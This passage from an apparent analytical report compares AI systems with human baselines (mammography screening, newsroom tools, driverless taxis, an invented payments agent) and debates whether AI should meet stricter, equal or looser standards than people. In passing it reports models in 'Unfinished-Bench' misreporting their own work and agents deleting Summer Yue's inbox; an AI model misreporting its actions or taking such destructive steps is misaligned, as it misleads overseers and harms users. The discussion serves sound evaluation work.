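| Cancers found at screening (95% confidence interval) | 80.5% (76.4% to 84.2%) | 73.8% (68.9% to 78.3%) |
| Healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers that appeared between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The AI-supported procedure found a larger share of cancers without more false alarms. It also reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44%, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*.

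The 80.5% and 73.8% have different denominators. Each is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, which are those that came to light later, before the next screening or within about two years. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the sizes of the groups as 53,043 and 52,872. The published rates then imply roughly these numbers:

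- With AI, screening found 338 cancers and 82 appeared later (338/420 ≈ 80.5%).
- Without AI, screening found 262 cancers and 93 appeared later (262/355 ≈ 73.8%).

The AI-supported procedure found about 76 more cancers, but only about 11 fewer appeared later, a difference that could be due to chance. Because the researchers assigned women at random, both groups should have had nearly the same number of cancers at the start. Most of the 76 would therefore probably have gone undetected for at least two years. Finding them early is valuable if they would have become dangerous, and much less so if they would have stayed harmless. The trial's comparison of the two percentages can't show which is true.

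For a Swedish hospital that has two radiologists read each scan, this is the right comparison. It does not show whether the AI system is more accurate than a radiologist, or what would happen without radiologists, because radiologists read the scans in both groups. A clinic where one radiologist reads each scan should also be careful in applying the result, because the benefit of adding AI there could be larger or smaller.

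A procedure can also be much weaker in practice than on paper, as the missing signatures in Prince George's County show. A company that compares its agent with the procedure in its manual may be using a baseline that its staff never followed.

### A person assisted by AI

Although Reuters' rule compares a tool with a person, its journalists often use the tool and then check the result. Thomson Reuters' *The tools that keep Reuters journalists and its customers ahead* describes tools whose output journalists edit before readers see it, including one that more than 100 translators use to improve machine translations. Reuters also uses AI to draft urgent news items from company press releases. Its editor-in-chief, Alessandra Galloni, says in Press Gazette's *News agency bosses Reuters and PA explain differing red line* that a person makes sure these items are correct before Reuters sends them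 out.

Readers see the errors that remain after a person has worked with the tool. Even if the tool makes fewer errors than a translator, published stories may not contain fewer, because an editor may read a fluent machine translation less critically. To find out whether the tool reduces published errors, Reuters would have to compare finished stories by translators who used it with those by translators who didn't.

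The result may differ between groups of staff. In WAN-IFRA's *From lab to newsroom* (2025), a member of the Reuters team describes a tool that wrote synopses for editors. Junior editors worked faster with it, but senior editors took longer because they analyzed the AI's choices and reread the original text. Their extra reading may have made the synopses more accurate, so time alone is a poor measure of which group benefited.

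A person assisted by the AI is the natural comparison for an employer buying a tool for its staff. The comparison also matters for full automation. If a clerk using the agent releases fewer unsigned payments than either the clerk or the agent alone, the agent alone is not the best choice, even if it beats the unassisted clerk. But a short trial can make assisted staff look better than they will be later, because people are likely to check a new tool closely in its first weeks and may check less once it has been right a few hundred times.

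### No service at all

Sometimes nobody would do the work if the AI didn't. Thomson Reuters says its summary tool produces bullet points for 94% of major stories, up from 33% before. For about six in ten major stories, the alternative to an AI summary was no summary. Comparing the tool with a skilled summarizer would therefore miss most of its effect.

This comparison suits decisions to extend a service to people who now go without, but it is easy to abuse because "better than nothing" sounds like a very low bar, even though doing nothing is sometimes the safest option. Suppose the payments agent works at night, when no clerk is on duty. Without it, an unsigned invoice would wait until morning, and the company would make no unauthorized payment. The agent's 1.5% deviation rate must then be compared with zero, and its only benefit is that some suppliers are paid a few hours earlier.

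New journeys by driverless taxi also add risk. Waymo's figures imply that when one of its cars replaces a human driver for a mile, the risk of an injury crash falls by 82% of the average driver's risk. If the passenger would otherwise have stayed at home, the risk rises by 18% of that average. Between four and five new miles would cancel the benefit of one replaced mile, so Waymo's taxis would probably reduce injuries even if many of their trips were new. For a car only slightly safer than the average driver, a small number of new trips would cancel the benefit.

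### A worked deployment decision

In an example with invented numbers, a company's clerks release 2% of the unsigned payments they receive. A reviewer checks every payment before the money leaves the account and catches 70% of the unsigned ones the clerks release. The company is considering a model that releases only 1.5% of unsigned payments. In a trial, however, the reviewer trusts the model more than the clerks and catches only 40% of the unsigned payments it releases.

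| | Clerks | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Unsigned payments released | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| Share of these that the reviewer catches | 70% | 40% |
| Unsigned payments that leave the account | 0.6% | 0.9% |

The model performs better than the clerks, but the procedure as a whole would let 90 out of 10,000 unsigned payments leave the account with the model, compared with 60 with the clerks. A company that compared only the clerks' rate of 2.0% with the model's 1.5% would deploy the model and end up with 50% more violations.

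The reviewer misses 60% of the model's violations, so the model breaks even at a deviation rate of 1.0%, when 0.6% get through. The company could also improve the review, and the model would break even at its present rate of 1.5% if the reviewer caught 60% of its violations. If the company hid who had handled each payment and the reviewer went back to catching 70%, only 0.45% would get through, which is below the break-even level of 0.6%. That estimate might be too optimistic if the reviewer tends to miss the same violations as the model.

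Now suppose the company has a careful clerk who releases only 0.5% of unsigned payments. If the reviewer still catches 70% of those, 0.15% get through, and the model would break even at a deviation rate of 0.25%. But the reviewer might trust a careful clerk as much as they trust the model. If the reviewer caught only 40% of the clerk's violations too, 0.3% would get through and the break-even rate would be 0.5%.

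So far, every violation has counted the same. In practice, a clerk might mostly release payments to familiar suppliers whose second signature arrives the next day, while the model might be more likely to pay a fraudster. The general formula is

break-even rate = *h* × (*u*ₕ / *u*ₘ) × (*c*ₕ / *c*ₘ),

where *h* is the clerk's deviation rate, *u* is the share of violations that the reviewer misses and *c* is the average cost of a violation that gets through. The small letters h and m stand for human and model. If a missed violation by a clerk costs $1,000 on average, and one by the model costs $3,000, the model's break-even rate is

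2% × (0.3 / 0.6) × (1,000 / 3,000) ≈ 0.33%.

With the reviewer catching 70% of the clerks' violations and 40% of the model's, the break-even rates are as follows.

| | Model's violations cost half as much | Same cost | Model's violations cost three times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary clerks (2%) | 2.0% | 1.0% | 0.33% |
| Careful clerk (0.5%) | 0.5% | 0.25% | 0.08% |

The model's actual rate is 1.5%, so it should be deployed in only one of these six cases, when it replaces ordinary clerks and its violations cost half as much as theirs. It would then let more unsigned payments through, 90 instead of 60 out of every 10,000, but they would cost $45,000 instead of $60,000.

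A real company would not know these rates in advance, and some are much harder to measure than others. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 0.6% and 0.9%, it would need about 13,000 unsigned payments for the clerks and as many for the model, while the clerk in the first example received only 50 a year. The difference in the reviewer's catch rates, which is the main reason not to deploy the model in this example, is far easier to detect. About 40 violations by clerks and 40 by the model are enough to distinguish a 70% catch rate from a 40% one. The company could insert these violations into the reviewer's ordinary work, with a safeguard that keeps the money from leaving.

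This company was changing one step in a process that already had a check, so the whole procedure was the right comparison. For other decisions, a different comparison fits better.

| Decision | Compare with | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Let a system take over work from good and bad workers alike | Average practitioner | The mean error rate, and the rate of the most harmful errors separately |
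| Let a system work without supervision | Careful and competent practitioner | The error rate of trained, rested people who are following the rules |
| Give a system cases that now go to a specialist | Best expert | Specialists' results on the same cases |
| Replace a particular team | The people who would do the work | Their error rate on an ordinary day, and after better training |
| Change one step in a process with checks | Whole procedure | Failures that get past every check, weighted by cost |
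| Buy a tool for staff | The same staff without the tool | Errors in the finished work, once the tool is no longer new |
| Offer a service to people who now go without | No service at all | The harm from errors, and the harm from going without |

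## Whether AI should meet the same standard as people

Suppose the company in the last example compares the agent with its ordinary clerks, working with the reviewer. With the clerks, 0.6% of unsigned payments leave the account. A developer offers an agent that would keep the rate at 0.6%. The company still has to decide whether matching the clerks is good enough, or whether the agent should do better or may do somewhat worse.

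### The same standard

The argument for one standard goes like this:

1. A deviation matters because of the harm it does to the people it affects.
2. The same harm is equally bad whether a person or a model causes it.
3. A stricter standard for models would keep out some that do less harm than the people now doing the work.

Therefore a model that does no more harm than those people should be acceptable.

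Driverless cars are the best-known example. *How safe is safe enough?* (Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2021) cites a report by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, which compared allowing these cars on the road once they were 10% safer than the average driver with waiting until they were nearly perfect. Allowing them early would save hundreds of thousands more lives over 30 years, partly because the cars would collect data that helped engineers improve them.

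The argument's main weakness is that it treats the model's quality as fixed, when a strict standard might make developers improve it. Suppose human drivers cause 100 deaths a year, and self-driving cars that are 10% safer could replace them all today. The developer would make the cars 80% safer within a year, but only if the regulator insisted. Over five years, accepting the cars now would lead to 5 × 90 = 450 deaths, while insisting on the improvement first would lead to 100 + 4 × 20 = 180. If the developer would have made the improvement anyway, accepting the cars now would lead to 90 + 4 × 20 = 170 deaths, so insisting would lead to ten more deaths.

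The case for holding AI to the same standard as people depends on whether developers would improve reliability without being forced to. They do improve capability voluntarily, but Rabanser and colleagues found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability.

### A stricter standard

People who want models to do better than professionals can argue as follows:

1. Every copy of a model shares its flaws, so a failure can repeat at scale.
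2. A model's failures may be unlike those that existing safeguards were built to catch.
3. A licensed professional can answer for a failure, for instance by losing the license, and a model cannot.
4. An agent should meet a stricter standard if its failures spread further, are harder to catch or leave nobody answerable.

Therefore a model should deviate less often than the people it replaces.

The Boeing 737 MAX, though not an AI model, shows how a software flaw repeats. One of its automatic systems could push the nose down based on a single sensor's reading. A false reading contributed to the crash of a Lion Air flight in October 2018, which killed 189 people. Less than five months later, the same design contributed to an Ethiopian Airlines crash that killed 157.

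Defenders of a single standard can cite the same case. Regulators grounded the whole fleet after the second crash, and Boeing changed the software to compare two sensors. Nobody can correct every member of a profession at once, and some pilots still land from unstable approaches. A company can also test an agent on thousands of unsigned payments before it handles any money, which no job applicant would accept. But Boeing's correction came only after a second crash, and fixing every copy at once helps only if someone notices the first failure and acts on it. A bad update also reaches every copy at once.

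Repeated and unfamiliar failures both cause harm, so someone who believes in a single standard should already be counting them. In the break-even formula, unfamiliar failures increase the share of violations that the reviewer misses, and repetition can increase the harm those violations cause. A company that has measured both and still demands a further margin is counting them twice. But it will rarely have measured either for a new model, so a margin is a sensible precaution that it can reduce as evidence comes in.

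A company can also require strong evidence that an agent meets a standard no higher than the one for people. Suppose it asks only that the agent match the clerks, who release 2% of unsigned payments, but wants 95% confidence that the agent's rate is below theirs. In a test of 1,000 unsigned payments, the agent may then release at most 12. An agent exactly as good as the clerks would pass less than 5% of the time, and one with half their rate would pass about 79% of the time. An agent therefore has to be considerably better than the clerks to have a good chance of passing.

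### Reasonable care and defective products

Professionals can make errors without being legally negligent. In common-law countries, a patient who sues a doctor for negligence generally has to show that the doctor failed to use reasonable care, meaning the skill and care of a competent member of the profession. Under the English case *Bolam* (1957), doctors are not negligent if they follow a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts. *Bolitho* (1997) added that this opinion must stand up to logical analysis. A radiologist is usually not liable for missing a tumour that competent colleagues would also have missed. The court judges the radiologist's conduct in that one case, so it does not need to know the radiologist's error rate.

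When a product causes harm, US courts mainly judge the product instead of anyone's conduct. In most states, a manufacturer is liable for a car that left the factory with a cracked brake pipe, however careful the manufacturer was. Copies of a model are identical, so someone suing over an AI agent would more naturally allege a bad design or a missing warning than a flaw in one copy. To judge a design, many US courts ask whether a reasonable alternative would have reduced the risk, which is close to asking whether the developer took reasonable care. Courts have not settled when software counts as a product.

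The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive expressly includes software and applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. Its test is whether a product is as safe as the public is entitled to expect. This may be stricter than reasonable care, but it does not require zero error. The directive covers injury and some damage to property and data, so a company whose AI agent paid a fraudster would probably have to rely on its contract with the developer.

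The company that uses an agent may also be held responsible for what the agent does. In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after the airline's chatbot gave him wrong information about bereavement fares. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make sure the chatbot was accurate.

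A model can't answer for its failures, which is a good reason to require that someone else can, with enough money or insurance to pay for the harm. It is a weaker reason to demand a lower deviation rate, because a lower rate doesn't help people hurt by the remaining failures.

Legislators often try to solve the problem by having a person approve the model's decisions. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, cite a count of more than 40 US government policies that require people to take part in or oversee algorithmic decisions. They warn that a person and a machine working together create problems that neither has alone. The reviewer who trusted the model and caught only 40% of its violations is one example.

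Human review can also hold AI to a stricter standard than people without anyone noticing. The law firm Debevoise & Plimpton points out that many rules on AI imply that the machine is wrong whenever it disagrees with a person. A tester who counts every human override as a model error blames the model for the reviewer's mistakes as well as its own. The firm suggests settling disagreements according to how much harm each kind of error would do. If a dermatologist and a machine disagree about a mole, an unnecessary biopsy does little harm and a missed cancer may be fatal, so either one's suspicion should be enough to order the biopsy.

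### Whether AI has to explain itself

Philosophers argued about double standards for transparency before double standards for accuracy. In 2018, a committee of the UK House of Lords said nobody should deploy an AI system that could substantially affect a person's life unless it could fully and satisfactorily explain its decisions. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, replied that people cannot meet this standard either. A judge can give reasons for a sentence but may be unaware of other influences on it. Zerilli and colleagues think AI systems should explain themselves roughly as people do, for example by stating which factors counted most.

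People may overestimate how well they understand human decisions. Young (2022) describes research by Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues, who think this is why people demand explanations from algorithms but not from judges, recruiters and doctors.

Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, accepts for the sake of argument that AI is as transparent as people, but denies that this is enough. The hidden processes behind human decisions are long familiar and much the same from person to person, so others know roughly what to expect from them. The processes behind AI decisions vary with the system's training, change quickly and might lead to decisions that no person would make. Hill would be equally wary of people whose minds were this varied and unfamiliar, so asking more of AI is not a prejudice against machines.

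This is a good reason for caution with new models, but it weakens as evidence about a particular model accumulates. Hill's contrast also applies mainly between different models and between versions. Copies of one version are far more alike than people are, so their failures are easier to study but also more dangerous if nobody studies them.

Other critics of Zerilli and colleagues point out that engineers can inspect and change a program's design much more easily than a brain, so it makes sense to ask more of programs than of people. For example, investigators of the 737 MAX crashes needed to know that the system relied on one sensor, and an account of what the software "believed" would not have told them that.

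Another reply is that people who give a reason also commit themselves to acting on it. In one set of experiments, researchers secretly swapped a photograph that participants had chosen for one they had rejected. Many participants did not notice and explained a choice they had never made. But when they later chose again between the same photographs, they tended to pick the one they had defended, so their false explanation still predicted their later choice.

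For steering, the more useful property of an explanation is that it predicts behavior, and a company can test this in both the clerk and the agent. It could ask each why they held an invoice, then give them other invoices to which the same reason applies and count how many they hold. Several models in *Unfinished-Bench* misreported what they had done, which is some reason to doubt the agent's explanations.

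Zerilli and colleagues concede that a stricter standard would probably be justified if AI became significantly more accurate and less discriminatory than people. This resembles the question about alternative designs in product law. If developers could easily build an agent that released 0.1% of unsigned payments, one that released 2% would be a poor product even though it matched the clerks.

### A looser standard

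Mainz, Munch and Bjerring (2023) argue in *Two Reasons for Subjecting Medical AI Systems to Lower Standards than Humans* that cost and speed can justify using a medical AI system that is less accurate than the best clinician reasonably available.

The argument from cost is that health budgets are limited, so a cheaper but less accurate system frees money for other care. If that care does more good than the system's extra errors do harm, patients as a whole are better off with it.

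Mainz and colleagues cite a study which found that AI could save Singapore about $15 million a year in diabetic screening by 2050, with no expected loss of accuracy. A hospital could accept that system without lowering its standard. They also cite a review of AI in musculoskeletal radiology, where AI did worse than clinicians in only 3.8% of studies, by about 5% on average. Hospitals may therefore rarely have to trade accuracy for money, at least in that field.

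Mainz and colleagues accept a limit on such trades. Suppose a hospital adopts a cheaper but slightly less accurate test for stomach cancer and spends the savings on treating broken ankles. A utilitarian would approve if the total benefit were greater. Many other philosophers would object that a few people face a higher risk of death so that many can walk slightly better. Mainz and colleagues do not take sides, but they note that their argument is safest when money saved on milder diseases is spent on more serious ones.

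Their argument from speed applies when a slow decision can do severe harm and the harm from unnecessary treatment is acceptable compared with the harm from late treatment or none. Sepsis meets both conditions. They report that every hour of delay raises the risk of death by about 8%, that the usual treatment of antibiotics and fluids is fairly safe for the individual patient, and that Sepsis Watch can predict sepsis a median of five hours before it becomes clinically apparent.

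In their invented example, doctors and an AI system each assess 100 patients.

| | Doctors | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 80% |
| Patients wrongly treated for sepsis | 5 | 10 |
| Deaths from missed sepsis | 5 | 10 |
| Deaths from late treatment | 10 | 0 |
| Total deaths | 15 | 10 |

The AI system makes twice as many errors but loses five fewer patients. That result depends on how one reads the example, because the paper also says that all 100 patients have sepsis and that the doctors detect 90 of them and the AI system 80. On those figures, the doctors would miss 10 patients and lose 10 more to delay, while the AI system would miss 20, so 20 patients would die in either case. A faster system saves lives only if it misses fewer additional patients than delay would have killed.

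The argument is sound when that condition holds, but the standard is looser only for diagnoses. The AI system does better than the doctors when measured by deaths, so it would pass the same standard as people. The argument from cost is different because the stomach cancer patients get a worse service than before.

A hospital could also use both, treating the patients whom the AI system flags early and having doctors examine the rest later. The doctors would probably catch some of the cases the system missed. Speed is therefore a better reason to add a less accurate system than to remove the doctors.

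Speed justifies holding an AI agent to a looser standard than a person when it freezes suspicious payments, because stolen money is hard to recover and an honest supplier can usually wait a day. For the same reasons, speed doesn't justify a looser standard for releasing payments. Lower cost might justify a few more wrongly released payments if the company saves more on salaries than it loses, but only if it is risking its own money. It shouldn't keep the savings if pensioners, for example, would bear the losses.

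### What people demand

Surveys and experiments show that people often hold machines to a stricter standard than they hold other people. This does not make the stricter standard right, but public acceptance still matters, because a safer car can save lives only if people are willing to ride in it.

Shariff and colleagues asked 1,745 Americans how safe a ride-sharing car would have to be before they would ride in it. Only 11% would accept a self-driving car that was 10% safer than the average driver. The median respondent also believed that 66% of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did.

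Some of this reluctance could be reasonable, because most drivers can be safer than the average. In the earlier invented example, a few bad drivers raised the average crash rate so much that a car 10% safer than average would still crash about 30% more often than a careful driver. But drivers cannot all be as safe as they think. In a second survey, the median respondent claimed to be safer than 76% of drivers, when the true median is 50% by definition.

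A third study, with 1,925 participants, provides cleaner evidence of a double standard because participants considered being driven by another person as well as by a machine. On average, they wanted a human driver to be safer than 68% of drivers and a self-driving car to be safer than 79%. Telling people that most drivers overrate themselves lowered the level of safety they wanted from human drivers but had no clear effect on the level they wanted from self-driving cars. The question treated the safety record as known, so doubts about untested software do not easily justify the gap. However, the cars were hypothetical, and people may behave differently with real ones.

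Another survey, described in Security Magazine's *Survey Says Self Driving Cars Should Reduce Traffic Fatalities*, found that the public wanted self-driving cars to be four to five times as safe as human drivers. By Waymo's own figures, its cars already meet that standard for injury crashes (3.77/0.67 ≈ 5.6), though there is too little data to tell whether they meet it for deaths.

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) tested how people react when they see a machine make mistakes. In five studies, participants predicted outcomes such as the success of business students, then chose whether to tie their bonus to a person's forecasts or a statistical model's. The model was more accurate in every study. Yet participants who had seen its forecasts, and therefore its errors, chose it less often than those who had not. In three of the four studies that tested this, the effect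 remained statistically significant even among people who had seen the model beat the human.

It was reasonable for people to lose some confidence in the model. In one study, people who had seen no forecasts expected it to rank 30 of 50 US states exactly right by number of airline passengers, and it got six. But they also overestimated the human forecaster, who got two right when they expected about 17. Seeing errors reduced confidence in the model in all four studies that measured this, but reduced confidence in the human in only one. A manager who sees an agent release one unsigned payment and gives the work back to the clerks could be making the same mistake of judging only the machine by its errors, unless someone has also counted the clerks' violations.

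Later research suggests that this aversion is neither fixed nor universal. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2020) found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly. MIT Sloan (2025) describes an analysis of 163 studies with more than 80,000 participants. The analysis found that people prefer AI only when they think it is more capable than a person and the task does not need a personal touch, according to MIT's *How we really judge AI*. Checking signatures hardly needs a personal touch, so a payments agent may face less resistance than an AI doctor.

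*Not all AI is created equal* (2025) combined 440 results from about 76,000 people and found a small average aversion to AI, about a fifth of a standard deviation. The paper concludes that this aversion depends heavily on context, is changing rapidly and often results from how researchers study it.

### "No deviation" and "less controllable"

Some people demand that an AI agent never deviate from a valid instruction, which is different from claiming that models are less controllable than professionals. An agent fails the demand if *m* is above zero, but it is less controllable, on this measure, only if *m* is above *h*. If the clerks release 2% of unsigned payments and the agent releases 1%, the agent fails the demand but still follows the rule better than the clerks.

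People easily slide from one claim to the other. The agents that deleted Summer Yue's inbox proved only that *m* is above zero.

Someone can consistently hold that a model should never break certain rules, even if professionals do. But this stricter standard needs its own argument, such as the danger of repeated failures. The claim that professionals are more controllable doesn't support it, because pilots, nurses and federal cardholders would all fail a standard of no deviation.

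No amount of testing could confirm that an AI agent will never fail. If a company can't tolerate an action happening even once, such as sending its entire cash reserve to a stranger, it should not rely on a clerk's or an agent's obedience to prevent it. It can instead have the bank block any transfer above a certain amount, whoever requests it.
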